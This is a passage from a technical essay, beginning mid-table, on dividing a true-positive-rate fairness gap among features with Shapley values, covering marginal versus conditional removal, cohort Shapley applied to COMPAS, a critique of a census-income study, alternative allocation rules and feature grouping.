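| x1, or x1 and x3 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.26 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x1 and x2, or all three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Share of x1 (income)** | **0.285** | **0.137** |
| **Share of x2 (payment history)** | **0.015** | **0.027** |
| **Share of x3 (unread copy)** | **0** | **0.137** |

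With the usual Shapley weights, the conditional share of x3 is

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.26-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.26-0.26) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.3-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3-0.3) \approx 0.137$$

The copy, x3, receives credit only when it is added before income. Including it also changes payment history's share. Without x3, conditional removal gives income 0.28 and payment history 0.02. With x3, income and its copy together receive 0.273, and payment history receives 0.027. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues derived this effect for any redundant column in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They point out that two fairness audits of the same function could reach different numbers because one listed an extra column.

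### The group as a player

We can also replace the copy with the applicant's group, which the model does not read either. Once the group is known, conditional removal draws missing inputs only from that group's actual positives. Averaging over everyone in the group then gives the group's own TPR, whatever other features are present. Every coalition that includes the group therefore has the full gap of 0.3. The group gets the largest share, 0.157, even though it has no effect on any decision. Income gets 0.137 and payment history gets 0.007.

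For any model, if the reference consists of the same actual positives whose TPRs the analyst compares, the sensitive feature accounts for the whole gap when it joins first. When it joins later, it adds whatever the earlier features have left unexplained. Its share is the full gap minus the average gap produced by the features that precede it. As long as every coalition's gap lies between zero and the full gap, a sensitive feature among five features receives at least a fifth of the gap, even if each of the other four is a perfect proxy, and all of it if the others carry no information about it.

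### Cohort Shapley and the COMPAS score

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applies this kind of calculation to COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The vendor keeps the formula secret, and race is not one of its inputs. Methods that change a model's inputs give zero to any feature the model does not use, so by that standard a model that ignored race would always pass. Mase and colleagues consider this standard unreliable because of redlining, the practice of using facts associated with a group to exclude it without naming it.

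Cohort Shapley works on one person at a time. For each coalition of features, it finds the cohort of people in the data who match that person on every feature in the coalition. The coalition's value is the cohort's average outcome. The empty coalition's cohort is everyone in the data. The Shapley formula then combines these values, and averaging a feature's Shapley values over a group gives that group's mean share for the feature. The conditional calculations for the loan classifier above are cohort Shapley applied to 200 actual positives.

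The method never constructs an imaginary person. It needs only a list of predictions, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. It can also divide other outcomes, such as actual reoffending or false positives. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that crediting features the model doesn't use is controversial, but they consider it essential for studying fairness.

The analysis covers 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and uses five features: number of prior offences, age, whether the charge was a felony, race and gender. Defendants with a COMPAS score in the fifth decile or higher counted as predicted to reoffend. Prior offences were grouped into five bands and age into three, so there are at most 120 combinations of features, with more than 40 defendants per combination on average. This largely avoids the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found with conditional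 removal on sparse data.

Subtracting the published averages for white defendants from those for Black defendants gives each feature's share of three gaps:

| Feature | Predicted to reoffend | False positives, per person | False negatives, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.040 | 0.004 | −0.007 |
| Felony charge | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Age | 0.030 | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| Race | 0.168 | 0.055 | −0.035 |
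| Gender | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Total gap** | **0.246** | **0.069** | **−0.046** |

Race raised the predicted outcome for every Black defendant, by 0.067 on average, and lowered it for every white defendant, by 0.101 on average. It accounted for 68% of the gap in predictions. By the rule derived above, the features added before race accounted for the other 32%, averaged over the possible orders of the features.

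The 68% has two possible sources. Race overlaps with the other four features, as the copy overlapped with income, and its share can also include the effect of anything the list leaves out. That could include COMPAS inputs missing from the data, or details lost in the bands, such as whether someone had two prior offences or three. An auditor can separate the two sources by measuring how much race adds when it joins last. If the score depended only on the four other features as banded, that last step would add nothing. Mase and colleagues published only the averages over all orders. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, and warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects.

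### Do the results cover the true-positive rate?

A false negative is a person who reoffended after the score predicted they would not. Mase and colleagues average false negatives over all defendants. This average equals the false-negative rate (one minus the TPR) multiplied by the share of defendants who reoffend, so the false-negative column does not split the TPR gap among the features.

Comparing the number of false negatives per 100 people in each group can hide a TPR gap completely. Suppose 50 of every 100 people reoffend in one group and 30 of every 100 in another, and the score misses 15 reoffenders per 100 people in both. The counts are equal, so there is no gap to divide among the features. But the false-negative rates are 0.3 and 0.5, so the TPRs differ by 0.2.

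Mase and colleagues also divided the prediction among the features for only the people who reoffended, which does split the TPR gap. They present the results as histograms, in which the effects of race for Black and white defendants are clearly separate, but they don't report average shares. Five features give only 32 coalitions, so anyone with the data could calculate the averages quickly.

They repeated the calculation for people who did not reoffend, to split the gap in false-positive rates among the features. They treat this gap as the equal opportunity gap because defendants prefer a low-risk label.

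In the same tables, gender would look unimportant to an analyst who examined only the predictions. Knowing that a defendant is a woman lowers the predicted outcome by only 0.002 on average, but lowers the estimate of actual reoffending by 0.085. Because the predictions barely reflect women's lower rate of reoffending, gender's mean share of false positives is 0.044 for women and −0.011 for men. This difference of 0.055 is as large as race's difference between Black and white defendants.

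### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index no credit. Conditional removal gave it some and reduced the credit of the other features. Chen and colleagues see conditional removal as a way to detect when a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature excluded from its inputs, although they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

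They also ran two tests to show where each form works better. In one, they trained a model on LendingClub loans and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the rankings came from marginal removal. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model a feature's Shapley value under marginal removal equals the change in the score when that feature moves to its average. The test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to change this lender's decision, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot help.

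The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then fitted a model designed to use few inputs. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated set and leave out the rest, some of which may be the true causes. Conditional removal spread the credit over the set and found more of the 40 genes. Marginal removal gave similar results with a different kind of linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

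Kumar and colleagues find both options unsatisfactory, because marginal removal relies on impossible cases, while conditional removal requires extra modelling and gives results that change with the list of features. Chen and colleagues reply that the two methods give meaningful answers to different questions, which they do not consider a flaw in the Shapley value.

According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal removal for almost all uses because conditional removal conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland instead prefer conditional removal for risk management, because marginal removal can produce implausibly large values for highly correlated features.

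For a TPR gap, each form of removal answers its own question:

| Question | Removal | Share of the unread copy of income |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model use in producing the gap? | Marginal | 0 |
| Which facts about people account for the gap in its decisions? | Conditional | 0.137 |
| Which columns would lead newly trained models to produce a gap? | Retraining | The same as income's |

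A lender accused of using race could truthfully answer the first question with a zero even if its model used postcodes as a stand-in for race. A regulator who suspects this needs an answer to the second question.

### What a zero share can hide

In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) use invented examples of university admissions to argue that both questions are worth asking. They measure disparity by mutual information, the number of bits a decision reveals about the protected attribute, so their figures are not shares of a TPR gap. In each example, group membership and ability are independent coin flips, coded 0 or 1. One of their two methods sets absent features to a constant and reruns the decision rule. The other uses only observed data and measures the information about the group that appears in both a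 feature and the decision.

| Example | Features | Decision | Running the rule again | Observed data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two scores, each group + ability | First score | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Amplification | Group + ability; ability | First minus second | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Masking | Group; ability | 1 if the two differ, otherwise 0 | 1/2 and −1/2 | 0 and 0 |

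In the duplicate example, a committee that relied on the second score's zero attribution might drop the first score and retrain on the second, which would bring the disparity back. In the amplification example, ability carries no information about the group, but subtracting it from the first score leaves only group membership. Both methods therefore give ability a share of the disparity, much as payment history received a share in the loan example even though it was equally common in both groups.

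Masking is the strongest argument against relying on observed data. The university admits high scorers from one group and an equal number of low scorers from the other. The overall disparity is therefore zero, and the method based on observed data assigns zero to both features. If the high scorers are the deserving applicants, one group has a TPR of 1 and the other a TPR of 0, so a TPR gap would reveal this particular scheme. With deserving applicants as the reference, both marginal and conditional removal assign the entire gap to group membership.

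Dutta and colleagues' second method also leaves a remainder when the listed features do not fully determine the decision, for instance because a human reviewer considered the protected attribute. In the COMPAS analysis, race was a player, so its share included any such remainder. An auditor could keep the remainder separate by leaving race off the list. The other features' shares would then add up to the part of the gap they can account for, and the rest would show up as unexplained.

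Some audits check only the protected feature's own Shapley values, which is enough for a linear model with independent inputs. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this check can fail when those conditions don't hold. An input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the model's score is a multiple of that input, and the protected feature is the input's square, either 1 or 4. Marginal removal gives the protected feature a Shapley value of zero because the model does not use it. Conditional removal also gives it zero because the average score is the same in both groups. Yet the scores are twice as spread out in one group as in the other.

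This matters once the model applies a threshold. Suppose the score equals the input, the lender approves scores above 1.5, and every applicant would repay. Half of one group then gets a loan and nobody in the other does, so the TPR gap is 0.5. Conditional removal applied to these decisions gives the protected feature a share of 0.25; the earlier zero came from explaining the scores instead.

Mougan and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict a person's group from all the other features' Shapley values together. If this classifier does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently by their definition, even if the groups' average predictions are equal. The test doesn't use true outcomes, which is convenient after deployment but means it cannot measure a TPR gap.

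### Objections to the Shapley value itself

Some criticisms apply to both forms of removal. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies several independent inputs, each averaging zero. Every input then receives the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the rest. In another example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², so a person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and any change to x would lower it. The Shapley value of x is 2, which might wrongly suggest that raising x would help. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

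Marques-Silva and Huang object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They define an explanation of a decision as a set of feature values that guarantees it, with no unnecessary members, and call a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one such set. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

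The loan model shows the simplest form of the problem. Low income alone guarantees refusal, so payment history does not affect the decision for an applicant with a low income and a clean record. The earlier calculation, which used all applicants as the reference, still gave payment history 0.10 and income −0.60.

One reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the mismatch is too severe for this reply to hold, because the feature with the largest Shapley value can be useless both for explaining a prediction and for finding a change that would reverse it. The reply still seems correct in the loan case, where the 0.10 measures how much a clean record raises the chance of approval when income may still be unknown. The figure is accurate for that purpose but would mislead an applicant who asks why the lender refused.

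The critics later narrowed their objection. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value functions used in earlier work and sets out properties that a better one must have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. For example, a coalition could be worth 1 if its features alone determine the decision and 0 otherwise. The refused applicant's low income would then receive all the credit. The 2024 paper finds such functions at least as hard to compute as the old ones. By July 2026, Marques-Silva's conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) covered both the flaws of Shapley values and ways to correct them.

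Relevance concerns single decisions, so it does not directly give a way to divide a gap between groups. But a feature the model never reads is irrelevant to every decision. Under this standard, the share of the gap assigned to race in the COMPAS results does not describe the model, though it could still describe the defendants.

### Dividing the gap among causal paths

A share for "income" or "prior offences" does not say how group membership came to be connected with that feature. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, therefore make the players causal paths instead of features. Their method, FACTS, starts from a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, drawn by experts or learned from data. It finds the paths that can carry a connection between the sensitive feature and the prediction, then uses the Shapley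 value to divide the disparity among them. (Fragkathoulas and colleagues also describe an unrelated method called FACTS.)

Pan and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which disproportionately affected ethnic minorities in the United States. One reason was unequal access to care, which both economic status and food insecurity can influence. A feature-based method could give access to care a single number, even though the path through economic status and the path through food insecurity call for different policies. FACTS also includes paths where a third factor influences both the sensitive feature and an input. Methods that follow only the effects of the sensitive feature miss these paths, so their results may not add up to the whole disparity.

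The main method divides the demographic parity gap, and an extension covers other measures, including the TPR gap. Restricting the data to actual positives makes the graph harder to interpret. Suppose wealth and diligence are unrelated in the population, but each helps people repay. Among people who repay, those with little wealth will tend to be more diligent, so the two become related. A path can therefore link group and prediction among actual positives even if it creates no association between them in the population.

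An older approach by Zhang and Bareinboim uses three categories. A direct effect runs from the sensitive feature to the prediction without passing through another feature, an indirect effect passes through one, and a spurious effect comes from a common cause. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains how they divide differences in error rates, including TPR gaps, in this way. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents the same division as a formula for equalised odds. For predictions in general, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) writes the direct effect on people in group a as

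$$DE = P(y_{a_1,\,W_{a_0}} \mid a) - P(y_{a_0} \mid a)$$

The first term changes the group from a₀ to a₁ but leaves the intermediate features, W, as they would have been under a₀. For COMPAS or the loan classifier, the term is zero because the group is not an input to the model. Any gap must then be indirect or spurious, and neither marginal nor conditional removal distinguishes the two.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) applies the Shapley value to the three categories of direct, indirect and spurious effects. It removes the effects from a predictor in every possible order and averages the changes in disparity and prediction error that result from removing each one. Dividing the average change in disparity by the average change in error gives the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

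All these methods need assumptions that cannot be derived from the records. To measure the indirect effect of group on the loan decisions, an auditor would have to know what income each person in group B would have had as a member of group A. Two economists with different causal graphs could reach different answers from the same 200 records, and testing the lender's model would not show which was right.

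## Changing the weights on coalitions: the 2026 census income study

Nearly all the calculations so far used the usual Shapley weights for the coalitions. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four other sets of weights to divide the TPR gap between men and women in the Adult data. Age had the largest share under every set of weights, but that share ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, compared with a total gap of 0.24. Marital status had a negative share throughout, although Begley and colleagues and Pelegrina and colleagues had found that it makes predictions on these data less fair.

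### Groups first, then features

The study used all 48,842 people in the data, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The inputs were age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status (married, never married or other). The model averaged the predicted probabilities of five classifiers: a decision tree, XGBoost, a linear support vector machine, logistic regression and a random forest. Sex defined the groups and was not an input. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues weighted the training data so that high and low earners counted equally, so they took 0.5 as the TPR of a random classifier.

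In the first stage the players are the two groups. A coalition of groups is worth the classifier's TPR among its members, divided by 0.5, and the empty coalition is worth zero. With two players the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{men}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{both}) + v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women})]$$

$$\phi_{\text{women}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{both}) + v(\text{women}) - v(\text{men})]$$

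Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$\phi_{\text{men}} - \phi_{\text{women}} = v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women}) = \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{0.5}$$

The published values are 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, a difference of 0.482. Multiplying this by the baseline of 0.5 gives a TPR gap of 0.241, so the first stage measures the ordinary gap in different units. With a baseline of 0.25, roughly the proportion of high earners in the data, the same predictions would have given a difference of 0.964.

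Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also attribute 65% of the classifier's performance relative to the baseline to men and 35% to women. These percentages are hard to interpret because the values behind them are not the groups' TPRs. With a baseline of 0.5, the men's value is the overall TPR plus the gap (0.806 + 0.241), which is above 1, and the women's value is the overall TPR minus the gap. The test data contain 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women, which implies TPRs of about 0.84 for men and 0.60 for women.

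In the second stage the players are the features. The analyst repeats the first stage for every subset of features and then divides each group's value among the features. The paper's appendix describes the classifier as trained on the features in the subset, so this is removal by retraining, and four features require 15 models. By additivity, the two stages produce the ordinary Shapley shares of the TPR gap, multiplied by two:

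| Feature | Part of men's value | Part of women's value | Difference | 95% interval | Share of TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 | 0.215 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 | 0.034 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 | 0.140 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 | −0.148 |
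| **Total** | **1.047** | **0.565** | **0.482** | **0.407 to 0.557** | **0.241** |

Only the differences are informative about the gap, because the two columns before them depend on the value assigned to the empty coalition. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues set it to zero in the second stage. If they had used 0.5, the value a random classifier would give each group, all eight numbers would be 0.125 lower, and education's share of the women's value, which the paper marks as highly significant, would be slightly negative.

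### Four other rules

All five rules are efficient, symmetric and additive. By the uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley value also satisfies the fourth Shapley axiom, the dummy axiom.

The equal surplus value is the simplest. Each feature receives the gap it produces alone, and all n features split the remainder equally:

$$ES_i = v(\{i\}) + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[v(N) - \sum_{j} v(\{j\})\Bigr]$$

The equal surplus value uses only the single-feature models and the full model, so ten inputs would require 11 models instead of 1,023. The consensus value is the average of the Shapley and equal surplus values. The solidarity value gives less weight to what a feature adds, which moves all the shares towards an equal split. The least-squares prenucleolus sets the shares so that the difference between a coalition's worth and its members' total share is as even as possible across coalitions.

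The table gives the differences between men and women under each rule. An asterisk marks those whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Feature | Shapley | Least squares | Consensus | Equal surplus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.409 | 0.624 | 0.817 | 0.131 |
| Years of education | 0.067* | 0.076* | −0.043* | −0.152* | 0.042 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.087 |
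| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.292 | −0.349 | −0.402 | −0.019* |
| **Total** | **0.48** | **0.48** | **0.48** | **0.48** | **0.24** |

The solidarity column has a smaller total because the solidarity value also halves the difference between the groups in the first stage. The column's entries are already shares of the TPR gap, while those in the other columns need to be halved to give shares. On the same scale, marital status has a share of −0.148 under the Shapley value and −0.019 under the solidarity value.

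The equal surplus value can give a feature a misleading negative share, as in the loan example with a copy of income that the model doesn't read. Under conditional removal, income and its copy each produce a gap of 0.26 alone, payment history alone produces none, and the full gap is 0.3.

| Rule | Income | Payment history | Unread copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.137 | 0.027 | 0.137 |
| Equal surplus | 0.187 | −0.073 | 0.187 |
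| Shapley, with income always before its copy | 0.273 | 0.027 | 0 |

The single-feature gaps add up to 0.52, which is 0.22 too much because the same fact counts twice. The equal surplus value subtracts this excess equally from all three features, so payment history ends up at −0.073 even though it never narrows the gap in any coalition it joins. By contrast, a feature's Shapley share can be negative only if the feature narrows the gap in at least one coalition.

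Breaking the dummy axiom can matter even more. Under marginal removal with the all-zero applicant as the reference, none of the same three features produces a gap alone. The equal surplus value therefore assigns each feature 0.1 of the full 0.3 gap, even the one that the model never uses, which has a Shapley value of 0.

The equal surplus value also has support for explaining single predictions. *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-Based Attribution Methods* (Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard, 2022) notes that researchers now question the rationale for using the Shapley value for this purpose, and proposes a method that shares properties with both the Shapley and equal surplus values. For a TPR gap with overlapping features, the computation saved by using the equal surplus value does not seem worth the risk of wrongly giving features negative shares, except perhaps when there are too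 many inputs to retrain the model on every subset.

### The majority vote and the intervals

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues test each feature's difference under all five rules and conclude that a feature contributes to unfairness if the test rejects a difference of zero under at least three of them. The test rejects zero under all five rules for age and weekly hours, and under four for marital status. For education, it rejects zero only under the solidarity value.

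The votes are not independent, because every rule uses the same 15 models and test data. The consensus value adds no independent evidence, because it is the average of the Shapley and equal surplus values. If those two values are both significant with the same sign, their average must be significant too, so agreement between those two rules is enough for a majority.

The other rules overlap as well. All five rules weight coalitions by size, and with four features there are only three sizes between the empty and full coalitions. The shares under the Shapley, equal surplus and least-squares rules therefore determine the other two. For marital status, they give a solidarity share of −0.019, which is the published value. The vote can show whether a conclusion depends on the weights, but not whether there is a problem in the models or the data. The sign change for education is more useful than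 the vote count for detecting such a problem.

The confidence intervals are a more valuable addition, since most earlier studies gave none for a feature's share. They come from a formula based on the normal approximation, which took about eight minutes for all five rules on a 56-core machine. The alternative, a bootstrap that recalculates the shares on 1,000 random resamples of the test data, took between 78 and 99 minutes for each rule.

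The formula and the bootstrap lead to different conclusions about the significance of education under the least-squares rule, although Amri-Jouidel and colleagues report that the two methods agree. The formula's interval, from −0.025 to 0.178, includes zero, while the bootstrap's, from 0.020 to 0.133, excludes it. The bootstrap intervals for this rule are roughly half as wide as the formula's for all four features. Both methods estimate the same sampling error, so a difference this large needs an explanation. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues mention discrepancies for education under two other rules and attribute them mainly to the small number of high-earning women.

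The interval for the overall TPR gap, 0.204 to 0.279, is too narrow for a different reason. Its width matches a formula that assumes equal TPRs for men and women, which is right for testing whether there is a gap but understates the uncertainty when the gap is known to be large. Allowing for unequal rates widens the interval to about 0.196 to 0.286. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 501 women. The paper gives the variance of the women's TPR as 5.7 times that of the men's, but this ratio reflects only the numbers of people. With TPRs of 0.60 for women and 0.84 for men, the ratio is closer to ten.

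The intervals show how much the shares would change with different test data but the same 15 models. They exclude variation from training because the formula holds the training data fixed. A new training sample would change the models too, especially those with a single feature.

A significant share also isn't evidence of a TPR gap, because large shares can cancel each other out. Proposition 3.1 in the paper's latest version (November 2026) ties equal contributions from every feature to equal opportunity for every subset of features, not just for the full model. An analyst should therefore test the gap and the shares separately.

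### The shares after mitigation

To check that the method finds no unfairness when there is none, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues corrected the predictions with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing algorithm for equalised odds. The difference between the groups fell from 0.482 to 0.047, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.122. A difference of 0.047 corresponds to a TPR gap of about 0.02.

Each feature's share also became small. Under the Shapley value, the differences were 0.018 for age, 0.001 for education, 0.008 for weekly hours and 0.019 for marital status, and none was significant.

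These results imply that the correction also covered the models for the smaller subsets. If it had covered only the full model, each feature's difference would have fallen by a quarter of 0.435, or 0.109, because the full model has a weight of one quarter in each share. Age would still have had a difference of 0.321, and marital status would have moved further from zero, to −0.405. The check therefore confirms that the shares are near zero when every model is fair, but it doesn't test whether they identify the right features when a model is unfair.

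The correction narrowed the gap mainly by making the model miss more high-earning men. The published TPR for everyone fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Combined with the numbers of men and women, this means that the men's TPR fell from about 0.84 to 0.69, while the women's rose from about 0.60 to 0.66.

### Does marital status widen or narrow the gap?

The three Adult studies differ in several ways at once:

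| | Begley and colleagues | Pelegrina and colleagues | Amri-Jouidel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity divided | Demographic parity gap | Absolute TPR gap plus absolute false-positive gap | Signed TPR gap |
| Inputs | 12, including sex and relationship | 10, including relationship but not sex | 4, without sex or relationship |
| Model | Neural network | Random forest | Average of five classifiers |
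| Class balance | Original | Equal, by deleting lower earners | Equal, by weighting |
| Removal | Marginal | Retraining | Retraining |
| Effect of marital status | Widens | Widens | Narrows |

The two later studies both retrained their models, so how they removed features cannot explain why they disagree. The remaining possible explanations are the quantity divided, the inputs and the model. An analyst could start from the 15 models that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues trained and change one of these at a time. Dividing a different quantity requires no more training, because the predictions stay the same. If marital status then had a positive share, the choice of fairness measure would explain the disagreement. If it did not, the analyst could add the relationship column, which brings the number of models to 31, and then replace the five classifiers with a random forest.

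If marital status narrows the gap, deleting the column should widen it. The Shapley share alone does not prove this, because the step in which marital status joins last has a weight of only one quarter. Combining the results of the five rules, which weight coalition sizes differently, shows that the model without marital status has a gap about 0.16 above the average for the four three-feature models. Unless that average is below 0.08, removing marital status would raise the gap above 0.241.

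The published shares are therefore consistent with one another but hard to reconcile with the census data. In the public training file, about 89% of high-earning men are husbands and about 63% of high-earning women are wives. A model trained only on marital status, with both classes weighted equally, should label married people as high earners. Its TPR gap would then be about +0.26, so marital status alone would widen the gap.

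Under the equal surplus value, two features' shares differ by the difference between their single-feature gaps. The published figures for age and marital status, 0.817 and −0.402, differ by 1.219. Halving this puts the age-only model's gap 0.61 above the marital-status-only model's. The age-only model would then have a gap of about 0.87. It would have to identify nearly all the high-earning men and almost none of the high-earning women from their ages alone, which is not believable.

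Either the second-stage figures contain an error, or the models behind them differ from the paper's description. Publishing the TPR gaps of the four single-feature models would probably show which is true. Until then, the negative share is weak evidence against the two earlier studies, and it is not a good enough reason for a lender or employer to keep marital status in a model.

### Restricting the order in which features join

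Instead of changing the weights by coalition size, an analyst can allow only some of the orders in which features join. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, gives each order π a probability w(π):

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

These shares satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry, so two interchangeable features can receive different shares. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature is known to cause the other.

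In the loan example, it makes sense to require income to join before its copy, which leaves three of the six possible orders. Income adds 0.26 in two of them and 0.3 in the other, an average of 0.273. Payment history keeps its 0.027, and the copy receives nothing. With the opposite restriction, the copy would receive 0.273 and income nothing, even though the model reads income and not the copy. Nobody can tell from the data which order is right, because the two columns are identical.

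*Asymmetric Shapley values* describes two general approaches. One adds causes to a coalition before their effects, which favours root causes. In a test that divided a neural network's accuracy among the features of the Adult data, age, sex, native country and race always joined before the other eight, which included education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share under the usual weights but the largest share under the restricted ones, because it predicts many of the features that join later.

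This approach can be uninformative for a TPR gap. If sex had to join first under conditional removal, with the actual positives as reference, the rule derived in the previous section would always assign sex the entire gap between men and women.

The other approach lets the effects of the sensitive feature join before the feature itself, which suits cases where the analyst regards some route from that feature to the decision as legitimate. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. When department joined before gender, gender's share was close to zero. In a second simulation, men were also more likely to have a referral that the data did not record. The admission rates were almost the same, 64% and 36%, but gender had a clear positive share even when department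 joined first. With the usual weights, gender had a non-zero share in both simulations, so the two cases were hard to tell apart.

In the loan classifier, the group's share of the gap depends heavily on the weights. With income, payment history and group as the players, conditional removal gives the group 0.157 of the 0.3 gap under the usual weights. The group receives the full 0.3 if it always joins first. If it always joins last, it receives zero, because the other two features fully determine the decision. An auditor who lets the group join last has already accepted income and payment history as legitimate reasons for the gap.

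Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found that dropping symmetry can have counter-intuitive consequences. By relating the shares to how much of the variance in predictions each feature explains, they constructed several cases where the method arguably identifies the wrong root cause. A plausible causal story is therefore not enough to justify restricting the orders, and an auditor could at least report the shares for the opposite order too.

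One restriction, that a given feature always joins last, requires no causal assumption. The feature's share under retraining is then exactly the amount by which the gap would shrink if someone deleted the column and retrained the model. For deciding whether to delete marital status, this number is a better first guide than the Shapley share.

### Which columns count as players

Before choosing any weights, the analyst must decide what counts as one feature. A marital status column with three categories can be treated as one player, or split into three yes-or-no columns that each get their own share of the gap. Ages can be exact or grouped into bands.

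Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much such choices affect explanations of single predictions. They used survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For each way of grouping ages, they trained a new XGBoost model and calculated everyone's SHAP values. The average importance of age grew with the number of age bands. For some people, age's rank among the columns changed by as many as 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places.

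The importance of race was similarly sensitive. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce it almost to zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model, and that combining White people with another group dilutes it.

In these tests the new categories changed both the model and its explanation, as they would under removal by retraining. A small share for race could mean that the model no longer separates the groups, or that it now separates them through another column. The TPR gap helps distinguish these cases. If the gap stays the same after a merger while race's share falls, other features must have taken over that share.

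Splitting one fact across several columns causes a different problem. Hwang and colleagues give the example of smoking stored as two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". An explanation can then credit both, although they contain the same information. For race, they solved this by adding up the shares of all its columns.

For a TPR gap, adding up the columns' shares is not quite the same as treating the columns as one player. In the loan example with conditional removal, the Shapley shares of income and its copy add up to 0.273. When the two are treated as a single player, that player receives 0.28 and payment history receives 0.02. The difference is larger for the equal surplus value, where the separate shares add up to 0.373. With a single income player, this rule also gives 0.28 and 0.02, so payment history no longer has a spurious negative share. Some of the disagreement between the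 rules therefore came from counting income twice.

An analyst who wants separate shares within the group can use the Owen value, which allows only orders in which a group's members join consecutively. Income and its copy then receive 0.14 each, and payment history stays at 0.02. Adding more copies of income to the group would split the group's 0.28 further without changing payment history's share.

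Miroshnikov and colleagues use groups of dependent inputs as the players when they explain a model's bias. Grouping also helps because, if the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional removal give the same shares, since one group's values then give no information about the others. In the loan data, the two forms of removal give nearly the same shares once income and its copy are grouped. Marginal removal gives 0.285 and 0.015, while conditional removal gives 0.28 and 0.02. The small difference remains because income and payment history are related among the actual positives.

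In the Adult data, marital status and relationship are the obvious pair to combine because they overlap so much. Grouping all related features would go too far, since age, education, hours and marital status are all somewhat related, and the resulting single player would receive the whole gap.

### Leaving joint effects undivided

The Shapley value always splits a joint effect among the features involved. An analyst can report the joint effect separately instead. For two features i and j, with the empty coalition at zero, it is

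$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$$

In the original loan example with all applicants as the reference, income alone produces a gap of 0.18, payment history alone produces none, and their interaction adds another 0.12. Reporting these three numbers instead of the Shapley shares of 0.24 and 0.06 shows that payment history matters only in combination with income.

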